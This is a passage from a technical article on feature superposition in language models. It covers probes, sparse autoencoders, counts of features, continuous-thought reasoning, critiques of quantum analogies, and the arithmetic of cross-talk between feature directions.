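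On a French text that mentions a dog, h is 0, just as it is on a text with neither feature. No readout, however complicated, can separate these cases, because it gets the same number in both. Only one text in 400 has both features, but that is one in 20 of the French texts, and the readout misses the French in every one of them. If all French texts mentioned dogs, it would miss the French every time.

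Whether features can safely share a dimension therefore depends on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models generally gave correlated features orthogonal directions when there was enough room. With less room, the models placed the directions as close together as they could, and with still less, they merged the features and represented only what the features had in common. Features that rarely occurred together tended to get opposing directions.

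### When a linear readout is enough

The argument against linear readouts assumed that the features were independent. If they aren't, they may need fewer dimensions than there are features. For example, if one feature is always the sum of two others, two dimensions are enough to represent all three, and a linear readout can recover them exactly.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, somewhat like the months of the year. They trained networks of different widths, with and without a ReLU. At widths below 6, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same circle as the linear one, so it was using the correlations. From 6 to 10, it switched to antipodal pairs, which need the ReLU. At 12, every feature had its own dimension. A ReLU network can therefore rely on either the correlations or the ReLU, depending on its width.

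A linear readout can also work for many independent features if one accepts a small error on each. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues for inputs with at most k of d possible features present. A layer with width proportional to k² log d / ε² is wide enough for one linear map to read every feature with an error of at most ε. Doubling k roughly quadruples this width, but doubling d adds only a fixed amount. Garg and colleagues also proved, under some restrictions, that no linear map can do much better than k². A readout that solves an optimisation problem for each input, searching for the sparsest explanation of the activation vector, needs a width roughly proportional to k.

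This is consistent with the claim that a linear readout gains nothing from overlap, because the two results use different measures of error. Consider a feature that is 1 on one text in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.0001. A readout that is always off by 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, a hundred times the variance, so R², the definition's measure, is about −99, a terrible score. But a later step that counts the feature as present when the reading is above 0.5 will always be right. That threshold is nonlinear, so the nonlinearity has only moved to a later step.

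### Six levels of claim about trained networks

Researchers agree that feature superposition occurs in toy models, but the evidence for it in trained language models is indirect, and different studies support different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which are easiest to understand using the French feature as an example.

1. *Representation*: some readout predicts whether a text is French better than a guess that ignores the activation vector.
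2. *Accessibility*: a readout of a stated kind recovers the French value to within a stated tolerance.
3. *Identification*: the direction that somebody has found really is the French direction, apart from its sign and length.
4. *Functional substitution*: the model behaves the same when somebody replaces its activation vector with a reconstruction made from the recovered features.
5. *Causal deployment*: changing the French value changes the model's output through the pathway that the researcher claims.
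6. *Mechanistic faithfulness*: an explanation in terms of the features correctly predicts what the model does under changes that nobody used to fit the explanation.

Reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the levels below it. For example, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour even if its directions are not the ones the model uses.

Checking the first condition of the definition requires knowing the directions themselves, which puts it at level 3. The second condition is a claim at level 2. A full demonstration of superposition in a trained model would have to reach both levels for more features than the layer has dimensions.

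### What probes show

A probe is a readout trained on labelled examples to predict one property from the activation vector. A successful probe establishes level 1 or 2 for that property. It doesn't show that the model uses the property, because even networks with random weights make many properties of their input readable.

A 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, probed the Pythia family of language models for more than a hundred properties, limiting some probes to a few neurons. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. This is what one would expect if features share neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues interpreted it as superposition. They did not try to show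 that there were more features than neurons.

They also switched off a neuron that detected French text. This increased the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The test goes some way towards level 5, but it provides little support in the larger model, since a neuron can detect French well without being important to the model.

Researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of. Even if a hundred probes succeed in a layer with thousands of dimensions, every feature could still have its own orthogonal direction.

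### What sparse autoencoders show

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activation vectors of the first without needing a list of properties. It turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions scaled by those numbers. The directions form its *dictionary*, and the numbers are its *latents*. If the activation vector is a sparse sum of more feature directions than it has dimensions, the hope is that training recovers those directions.

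Researchers have found latents with recognisable meanings in many models, and some evidence suggests that these latents capture what the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a network that had learned to predict chess moves, then scored how well single latents identified facts about the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for autoencoders trained on the same kind of network with random weights. But linear probes scored 0.98, so single latents missed much of the network's information about the board.

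Marks and colleagues went further by intervening on latents. In a small language model, about 100 latents accounted for most of its behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. This is decent evidence that latents are more useful units than neurons. However, removing the part of the activation vectors that the dictionaries failed to reconstruct severely disrupted the model, so the latents were not a full substitute for the activations.

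Level 3 is the weak point. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each sparse autoencoder 3,200 latents and set how many features it should use at a time to match the data, which nobody could do for a language model because the number is unknown. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK design explained about 67% of the variance of the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in its dictionary. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of the true directions.

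When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true of language, TopK recovered only 43%. The other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features, yet still accounted for about 71% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore rebuild the activation vectors fairly well from mostly wrong directions. The large difference between designs shows that failure isn't inevitable, and the invented features were independent, which real ones aren't. But the true features of a language model are unknown, so one can't check a dictionary against them to see which kind it is.

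### Dictionaries that were hardly trained

Researchers usually judge dictionaries for language models by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested how high these scores would be if the dictionary had learned very little. They trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, along with control versions in which some parts were held at or near their random starting values. One control kept the dictionary directions fixed. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent.

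To test interpretability, one language model described each latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The controls scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. On detecting a named concept from a single latent, the controls scored 0.69 and full training 0.72. On causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French, the controls scored 0.73 and full training 0.72. A paper that reported only the controls' scores could easily have presented them as a success.

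The closest matches to trained dictionaries came from the control whose directions could move, so they don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. Each direction in that control had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at a right angle to it. Two random directions in a layer of width 2,304 typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so this control could still learn a lot. The control with completely fixed directions did worse on the more demanding tests. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, and in a comparison of reconstructions it accounted for 58% of the variance, against 85% for full training.

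A test by Makelov and colleagues separates trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. They checked whether editing a few latents could reproduce the effect of a known change to the prompt, and dictionaries with fixed random directions did markedly worse. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the usual scores and not of sparse autoencoders in general, which seems right. A high interpretability score by itself is very weak evidence that a dictionary has found a model's feature directions.

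### What the scaling study shows

In 2025, Liu and colleagues asked how the loss should change with width if features overlap, rather than looking for individual features. Shi and colleagues also review this work. When many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, their squared dot products average about 1/m. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that the loss of a toy model with heavy superposition would fall in proportion to 1/m, and their simulations agreed. They then fitted the losses of open language models of different widths and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1.

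The agreement is impressive for such a simple argument, but it tests a consequence of overlap and doesn't identify any feature. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature, and measured the directions in the last part of the model, which turns activation vectors into predictions of the next token. Some of these directions must overlap, because a language model normally has many more tokens than dimensions. The study didn't measure the middle layers, so it doesn't show whether features there, such as "is written in French", also overlap. The predicted exponent also depends on how common the features are. In the toy model, the exponent was no longer 1 when their frequencies fell off steeply enough. The fit makes superposition a more plausible explanation of scaling but doesn't establish it, because other causes could produce a similar curve.

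### Why there is still no count of features

Together, these results make it likely that large language models represent more features than they have dimensions, but they don't show how many. In the scaling study, the number of features was assumed to equal the vocabulary size, and a probing study can find at most as many features as there are labelled properties.

Researchers choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder before training it. They have trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and another with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though about 12 million of those 34 million were ever active. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, warned that 30 million latents would not mean 30 million distinct features, because many of the latents probably overlap.

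A dictionary can overcount features. Makelov and colleagues considered data with two true features, each of which produced a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 random latents got a better combined score for accuracy and sparsity than the best dictionary with two latents. The usual training objective can thus reward splitting a feature into hundreds of pieces. Dictionaries can also undercount, because they tend to miss rare features.

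Enlarging the dictionary may never explain all the variance in a network's activations. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to results from dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B, and it levelled off with about 19% of the variance still unexplained. That figure is an extrapolation, and nobody knows how much of the unexplained variance consists of missing features.

The most stable count so far comes from a method that splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it in 2026 to a language model with about 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. But these components are pieces of computation and need not correspond one-to-one with features. The decomposition is also imperfect, because removing some combinations of supposedly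 unimportant components changed the output drastically.

A precise number of features reported for a real model may therefore be one that researchers chose. If someone writes that a layer of Gemma-2-2B contains 73,728 features, they are probably giving the size of a dictionary, which Korznikov and colleagues set to 32 times the layer's width before training the dictionary.

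## Judging claims that a model holds several answers at once

Readers who apply the quantum meaning of "superposition" to a language model are likely to believe that the model has no definite answer until somebody reads it, that reading it produces one, and that until then the model explores many possibilities in parallel without extra computation.

None of these follows from feature superposition. When a French text mentions a dog, the French and dog features are both present and are not alternatives. But if a text breaks off after "the animal was a" and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" a probability of 0.4, these are alternatives, because only one can be the next word. The test is whether one part can grow without shrinking the others. The French value can increase without changing the dog value, but a higher probability for "dog" means a lower total probability for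 the other words.

Some researchers use "superposition" for alternatives as well, so the three beliefs deserve a test.

### Undecided until somebody reads it

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as a "superposition of simulacra". A simulacrum is a character the model can play, and the paper defines the superposition as a distribution over all possible simulacra. It compares the chatbot to an improvising performer who hasn't studied one role in advance. The conversation makes some characters more probable and others less. At each step the model computes a probability for every next token, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities. Shanahan and colleagues call this step collapsing the superposition.

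Their main example is the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This couldn't happen if the chatbot had fixed on an object at the start.

So the object can be undetermined before the draw, but only in the way that the result of a coin toss is undetermined before the toss. Suppose the answers so far leave apple with a probability of 0.6, pear with 0.3 and plum with 0.1. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks apple below 0.6, pear from 0.6 to 0.9, and plum above that. A draw of 0.72 gives pear. Unlike the weights of a measured qubit, all three probabilities remain in the computer's memory after the draw, so anyone can print them or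 draw again. The program adds "pear" to the text, and the model computes everything after it from text that includes that word.

If the chatbot names the same object every time its last reply is regenerated, that doesn't show that it chose the object at the start, since its earlier answers may have ruled out everything else. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could write the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Regenerating only the last reply would then normally give the same object, because the choice is already in the text.

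They explicitly take no position on whether simulacra exist inside the model's activations. Their claim is about behaviour, so citing it as evidence about activation vectors would be a mistake.

### Passing on a vector instead of a word

Claims about activations come mainly from research on reasoning. A language model often does better on hard problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. After each token, the program feeds that token's embedding back into the model and discards the probabilities of the other tokens. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this loss. Soft Thinking feeds back a sum of token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, and requires no extra training. Coconut feeds back the model's last activation vector, which the model has to learn to use. Researchers call these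 vectors continuous thoughts.

The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) lists "the ability to encode superpositions of multiple reasoning paths simultaneously" among the advantages of such methods. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise argument for this. The task it studies is searching a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows. The model is given all the arrows, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must determine which candidate is reachable from the starting node.

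Suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, the start is A, and the candidates are E and G. Zhu and colleagues give every node an embedding of length 1, orthogonal to all the others. They then construct weights for a two-layer transformer, the standard architecture of language models, that produces these thoughts:

- at the start, A;
- after one step, (A + B + C)/√3;
- after two steps, (A + B + C + D + E)/√5.

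The first layer copies the two ends of each arrow to one position in the text. The second layer finds the arrows that begin at a node already in the current thought and adds the nodes where they end. A threshold then removes small errors and gives the remaining nodes equal weights. Finally, the model takes the dot product of the last thought with each candidate. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for E and 0 for G, so the model answers E.

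Zhu and colleagues write that one can regard these thoughts as superposition states in quantum mechanics, and single tokens as collapsed states. The vectors would be valid quantum states, since they have length 1. Measuring the last one in the basis of nodes would return each of A, B, C, D and E with probability one fifth, but the transformer gets E every time. Its threshold is also nonlinear, whereas a quantum state changes linearly between measurements.

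The nodes in a thought aren't really alternatives either, because B and C can both be reached. Only the path to the target is still undecided. The thought represents a set of nodes as a sum of their embeddings, much like the sets in vector symbolic architectures. It isn't feature superposition, because the embeddings are orthogonal.

The construction needs as many steps as the longest of the shortest paths between nodes. The best method known for a fixed-depth transformer that writes ordinary tokens needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Comparing two known methods doesn't prove that tokens must be slower, and Zhu and colleagues list such a proof as future work.

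They also trained a two-layer model of width 768 from scratch on graph questions that take three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. The same model with a written chain of thought solved about 75%, and a twelve-layer one solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The thoughts had larger dot products with reachable nodes than with unreachable ones, as the construction predicts, but the reachable nodes didn't have equal weights. By the fourth step, arrows on the path to the answer received an average attention score of 2.23, compared with 0.29 for all arrows starting at reachable nodes. The trained model therefore searched in parallel but increasingly favoured one path.

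The model saw only correct paths in training, so it is surprising that it kept other nodes at all. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified two-layer model. The number that controls how strongly the model follows arrows from its current nodes stays bounded during training, which stops the model from concentrating on one branch too early.

### What happens to a mixture in a pretrained model

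These results come from small models trained for one task. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested Soft Thinking in three 32-billion-parameter language models. It scored 2 to 6 percentage points below ordinary token sampling on average across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

To find out why, they collected nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B. At steps with a mixed input, they ran the model with the mixture, with its most probable token alone, and with its second most probable token alone. The predictions from the mixture were nearly the same as those from the top token, and often about as different as possible from those from the second.

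This could mean that there was little to mix. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is 0 for a single token and 0.69 for an even mixture of two. In QwQ-32B it averaged 0.18, about the same as for two tokens with weights of 95.5% and 4.5%. Even a model that handled such a mixture perfectly would mostly follow the top token.

Wu and colleagues' next test is therefore more informative. They chose steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations, set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 themselves, and applied the model's final readout to its earlier layers. Signs of both continuations grew during the first two or three layers, then the first continuation took over and the second faded. Adding random noise to the weights, so that the same token doesn't always dominate, improved the benchmark results.

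In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) mixed the embeddings of three words with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, using weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter. He put the mixture in a sentence and asked the model for its colour. If the model had kept the proportions, it would have given red a probability of 50%. The average over several sets of words and wordings was 99.5%.

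Backour also compared trained models with untrained copies that had random weights. He scored how well each model preserved the proportions of a mixture of two tokens, from 1 for perfect preservation to 0 for an abrupt switch from one token to the other at an equal mix. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 0.13 trained and 0.61 untrained, and the 0.8-billion version scored 0.63 and 0.82. The architecture distorts mixtures somewhat, training makes this much worse, and the larger models he tested generally lost more.

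Even a model that carried mixtures perfectly through its layers could lose them at the output. The last step is the softmax, a function that turns the model's scores into probabilities, and averaging scores is not the same as averaging probabilities. Suppose that after token A the model favours A's continuation over B's by about 55 to 1, and after B it favours B's by 55 to 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, from A's point of view, are 4 and −4. A mixture of 55% A and 45% B then gives

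0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−4) = 0.4,

which means odds of about 1.5 to 1, or 60% for A's continuation. Feeding this mixture back gives 69% at the next step if the odds stay the same, then 82%, 93% and 97%. A small majority has become almost everything in five steps.

With weaker preferences, the mixture fails in another way. If the logarithms are 1 and −1, 55% becomes 52.5%, then 51.2%, and so on towards 50%. A mixture that starts at 45% also ends up at 50%, so the information about which token was ahead is lost. The boundary between the two cases is a logarithm of 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The preferences Backour measured in two models were mostly above this boundary. The equation also describes a standard model of a magnet, in which a small majority of atoms pointing one way causes the others to align with them. That is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense, and it comes from classical physics.

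Unlike quantum collapse, this collapse happens as the model computes, whether or not anyone reads the result. It is also predictable. In the calculation, a 55% majority wins every time, while a quantum measurement with those probabilities would give the other result 45% of the time.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models can learn to keep mixtures, using the kind of graph question that Coconut's developers designed to reward parallel search. They further trained four pretrained models to use continuous thoughts. GPT-2 then answered 99% of the questions correctly, and it still did so when they removed its continuous thoughts. None of the other three models lost more than 1 percentage point from the same change. The final answer already dominated at the first thought, so the models had apparently found a shortcut that works out the answer directly from the question.

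Models trained from scratch behaved quite differently. In a two-layer model of width 768, removing the thoughts reduced accuracy from 96% to 31%, averaged over three training runs. That is below what guessing between two candidates would give, so removing the thoughts probably also disrupts the model in other ways. But the thoughts put the most weight on the correct next node and some on its neighbours, which supports the account of Zhu and colleagues.

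It isn't clear which part of pretraining makes language models worse at holding several answers at once. In the language model Pythia-1B, the last layers' predictions from evenly mixed inputs became more concentrated as training went on. This suggests that training on next-token prediction pushes a model towards a single answer. Yet small models that first learned to write out the reasoning as tokens could still learn afterwards to keep several nodes in a continuous thought.

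*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for larger-scale methods. It merges several candidate tokens into one vector during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for success. The spread of the model's choices shrank less than with single tokens. This is evidence that the model kept exploring during training, which is useful in itself, but it doesn't show that any one activation vector contained several lines of reasoning. A model can also explore by making different choices on different attempts.

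The claim that a model processes several answers in one vector is therefore plausible for a small model trained to do it, but doubtful for an ordinary language model that is only given a mixture. The most useful evidence would be a removal test like the one above, followed by a test that changes one of the supposed alternatives and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

### What parallel work costs

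Even where parallel search works, it takes model width and computation. The construction of Zhu and colleagues needs a width proportional to the number of different tokens, and it compares the current thought with every arrow at each step. An ordinary search program would also have to look at the arrows. The transformer still has to make these comparisons, though it makes many of them at the same time.

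Width also matters in training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of about 15 million parameters in different shapes. With two layers and a width of 768, accuracy was 96%. With twelve layers and a width of 320, it was 72%, and removing the continuous thoughts made little difference.

Feature superposition does not get around this, because computing new features takes much more width than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, compared the two for Boolean features, which are either 0 or 1. If only a few are present at a time, a width proportional to log d can be enough to represent d of them. Computing d new features, such as "is French and mentions a dog", requires a width of at least about √(d log d) for the families of tasks they studied. If d rises from a million to a trillion, log d only doubles, but √(d log d) grows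 about 1,400-fold.

The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design must be able to produce d results in any order, depending on its weights. There are d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 orders, and each needs different weights. Three results have six orders, so the weights must contain at least three bits. For large d, the number of bits is roughly d log d. A layer that connects m numbers to m numbers has m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, m² must be at least proportional to d log d, so m must be at least proportional to √(d log d). Adler and Shavit allowed the network to make some errors, and they also constructed networks that come close to the bound.

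Shi and colleagues stress that this limits a design that must handle a whole family of tasks. A network for one task can be much smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of computing, for every pair of input features, whether both are present. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

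Their alternative connects each neuron to a random group of features and gives it the value ReLU(number present − 1), so it is above zero only if at least two features in its group are present. To find out whether a text is French and mentions a dog, you average all the neurons connected to both features. Suppose there are ten such neurons, one of which is also connected to "is a recipe". If a text is French and mentions a dog but isn't a recipe, all ten have the value 1, so the average is 1. If it is a French recipe that doesn't mention a dog, only that one neuron has the value 1, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. The error stays small as long as few features are present at once.

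If the error and the maximum number of features present are fixed, the required width grows roughly with the square root of the number of input features, even when the inputs overlap. (The paper's abstract gives a slightly worse rate, the power 2/3.) These rates leave out large factors. In the version with one input position per feature, the width includes a factor of (log d)^8, where d is the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem has little bearing on networks of realistic size.

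Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks with random weights already make all these pairs readable, so a probe that finds "French and dog" doesn't show that a language model considers every combination of features at once.

Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether training actually finds such shared computations. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing with shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture.

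In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixture and changed the loss. With squared errors, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. With fourth powers, it handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features. Fourth powers penalise one large error more heavily than many small ones. For example, ten errors of 0.4 add up to more than one error of 1 when squared (1.6 against 1), but to much less when raised to the fourth power (0.26 against 1). Training can therefore find shared computations, but with them the network's outputs were about a fifth too small.

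A quantum computer can apply an operation to a superposition of many inputs, but a measurement returns only one result. Useful quantum algorithms need a further step that makes wrong answers cancel, so superposition alone does not provide useful parallelism, even in a quantum computer.

### Quantum formulas applied to meaning

Some researchers apply the mathematics of quantum mechanics directly to language models. In *Semantic Wave Functions* (2025), Laine proposes that each token in a model's vocabulary corresponds to a basis state, and that a meaning is a sum of these states with complex weights. A weight's magnitude gives the strength of one aspect of the meaning, and its phase carries additional information. An operator that depends on the word and its context then multiplies each part by its own factor.

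This doesn't require anything quantum to happen inside the computer. Laine presents the linear version as a starting point for exploring connections between the two fields and expects later versions to include nonlinearity. Borrowed mathematics can be useful here. For example, complex weights might be a neat way to separate how strongly a word has a meaning from how that meaning combines with others.

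An ordinary vector model can match much of what a model with complex weights does. Each complex weight is a pair of real numbers, so a list of n complex weights contains the same information as a list of 2n real numbers. Even the cross term that makes quantum amplitudes reinforce or cancel has a real counterpart. Adding the complex weights 1 and 0.6 + 0.8i gives 1.6 + 0.8i, whose squared magnitude is 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2. Adding the real vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.6, 0.8), whose squared length is also 3.2. Someone who measures 3.2 in a language model can't tell from that number which description is right.

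The basis states fit the activations poorly too. Basis states are orthogonal, but a language model usually has more tokens than embedding dimensions, so its token embeddings can't all be orthogonal. One could instead put the basis states in a larger space with one dimension per token, which is also the space of the model's output probabilities. But those probabilities have no phases, so the phases would have to come from somewhere else.

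To support the quantum description, a researcher would need a fixed procedure for extracting phases from a model's activations. The phases would have to predict something the researcher hadn't used to choose them, such as how the next-token probabilities change when two contexts are combined. The researcher should compare these predictions with those of a real-valued model with the same number of adjustable parameters. If both models predict equally well, the complex weights are a choice of notation.

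## Calculating interference between features

The complex weights and the real vectors above both gave 3.2 because each calculation contains a cross term. Physicists call this term interference. Interpretability researchers use the word for an error in reading features, but the two meanings share some arithmetic, so some conclusions about waves carry over.

### Two waves

Suppose two waves with the same frequency and amplitude reach the same point. A wave's intensity, the power it delivers, is proportional to the square of its amplitude. If each wave alone has intensity I, together they deliver

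2I(1 + cos φ),

where φ is the phase difference, or how far one wave lags behind the other, with 360° for a whole cycle. Waves in step (φ = 0) deliver 4I, twice the sum of the separate intensities. A quarter of a cycle apart they deliver 2I, and half a cycle apart they cancel completely.

Interference redistributes the waves' energy without changing the total. The average of cos φ over all phase differences is 0, so the average intensity is 2I, the same as without interference. When light passes through two narrow slits onto a screen, φ varies across the screen, and the energy missing from the dark stripes goes to the bright ones.

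The formula comes from drawing each wave as an arrow whose length is the amplitude and whose angle is the phase. The combined wave is the sum of the arrows, a + b, and its intensity is the squared length

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2a·b.

Each of the first two terms is I. The dot product of two arrows of equal length is their squared length times the cosine of the angle φ between them, so the cross term, 2a·b, is 2I cos φ.

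### Reading one feature

An activation vector is also a sum of arrows. When feature directions are only almost orthogonal, one active feature looks like several others being slightly active, and Elhage and colleagues called this interference. To read feature i, one takes the dot product of the activation vector h with the feature's direction wᵢ. Since h is the sum of all directions scaled by their features' values, the result is

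wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ,

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk.

Take the directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for dog and (0.707, 0.707) for recipe. A French recipe with a French value of 2 and a recipe value of 1 gives h = (2.707, 0.707). The French reading is 2.707, of which 2 is signal and 0.707 is cross-talk from recipe. The dog reading is 0.707, all of it cross-talk. The recipe reading is 2.414, of which 1 is signal and 0.707 × 2 = 1.414 is cross-talk from French, so the cross-talk is larger than the signal.

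The same arithmetic applies when somebody edits the activations. If they add the French direction once, the recipe reading rises by 0.707, even though the text is no more a recipe than before. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this interference is why steering, which pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction, often has side effects on other concepts.

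### What carries over from waves

If two features have directions of length 1, values of 1 and an overlap of c, the sum of their vectors has a squared length of 2(1 + c). This is the wave formula with I = 1 and c in place of cos φ, so the analogy is formal in Hesse's sense. But a readout takes a dot product and doesn't usually measure squared length. With an overlap of 0.6, the squared length is 3.2, while each feature's reading is 1.6. The squared length matters when a network rescales its activation vector to a standard length, as most language models do.

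The cosine also behaves differently in the two cases. The phase difference between two waves depends on where and when somebody measures them, so the same waves can strengthen each other in one place and cancel in another. Training fixes the overlap between French and recipe, and from then on it is 0.707 for every text. It has a sign and a size, but usually nothing corresponds to delaying one feature by a quarter of a cycle. (Networks with periodic features are an exception.)

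A layer also doesn't conserve energy. If the French feature has direction 1 and the dog feature has direction −1, they cancel to 0 in a French text about a dog, and no other number in the layer grows to compensate.

A ReLU affects positive and negative cross-talk differently. When a feature is absent, negative cross-talk produces a negative reading, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero, but positive cross-talk of the same size makes the feature look present. When the feature is present, negative cross-talk also causes an error because it lowers the reading.

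The toy model's three directions are 120° apart, so every overlap is −0.5. The first feature's reading is therefore f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. When only one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly, whatever its value. When all three are equal, they cancel, leaving h at zero and nothing from which to recover them. Three equal alternating currents, a third of a cycle apart, also add up to zero in the shared return wire of an electricity supply, but unlike the lost features, each current still delivers power to its own load.

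If five directions are spaced evenly in a plane, as in a regular pentagon, each has an overlap of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. If one feature has the value 1, the readings are 1, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809 and −0.809. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. Adding a constant of −0.309 before the ReLU also removes the two positive errors, but it lowers the correct reading to 0.691.

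Longer directions can make up for that loss, but only at one value of the feature. If the squared length of each direction is 1.447 and the constant is −0.447, a feature with the value 1 is read out as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature with the value 0.5 is read out as 0.276.

### How large the overlaps are

Two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have a typical overlap of about 1/√m, measured as the square root of the average squared overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives a width of 4,096 for the language model Llama 3 8B. At that width, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016.

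Suppose 50 other features are present, each with the value 1. Their contributions to a reading have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical total is √50 × 0.0156, or about 0.11. About three in every million absent features would then exceed a threshold of 0.5 and be wrongly counted as present. In a layer with ten million features, that would be about 30 false positives per input.

The same square-root rule applies to the amplitude of light waves. Fifty equal waves with random phases have, on average, 50 times the intensity of one wave, while fifty waves in phase have 2,500 times the intensity. Similarly, if 50 features each had an overlap of 0.0156 with the one being read, all with the same sign, the cross-talk would be 0.78 instead of the 0.11 expected with random signs.

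Trained directions needn't be random, but there is a limit to how well any arrangement can do. The *Welch bound* applies to d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d greater than m. Ignoring signs, the largest overlap must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

This is because the squared overlaps, counting each pair in both orders, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Dividing this by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the smallest possible average, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average.

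For three directions in a plane, the lower bound on the largest overlap is 0.5, which the 120° arrangement reaches. For five, the bound is 0.612, and the pentagon's largest overlap is well above it at 0.809. The pentagon still has the smallest possible total of squared overlaps, 7.5, but some pairs overlap more than others. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, roughly the size of Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, the bound is 0.0154. Adding more directions in 4,096 dimensions never raises it above 1/64. If the directions are random, the typical overlap is close to this limit, but the largest of the roughly eight billion overlaps would be around 0.1.

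The bound limits what one can guarantee from overlaps alone. If at most k other features are present, with values no larger than 1, the cross-talk can't exceed k times the largest overlap. With 128,000 features at this width, even an arrangement that met the bound would guarantee cross-talk below 0.5 only for k up to 32. The calculation with random signs shows that cross-talk usually stays below 0.5 even when 50 features are present.

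Cross-talk also depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues write the formula with a separate readout direction for each feature, which can differ from the feature's own direction. If the three features in the 120° arrangement are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, reading each one along its own direction gives a total squared error of 1.5. Multiplying every reading by 2/3 weakens both the signal and the cross-talk, and reduces the total to 1, the minimum for any linear readout. For the pentagon, under the same assumptions, multiplying by 2/5 reduces the total from 7.5 to 3. Calculating the error from a reported overlap therefore also requires knowing the readout and which features occur together.

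### Three meanings inside a network

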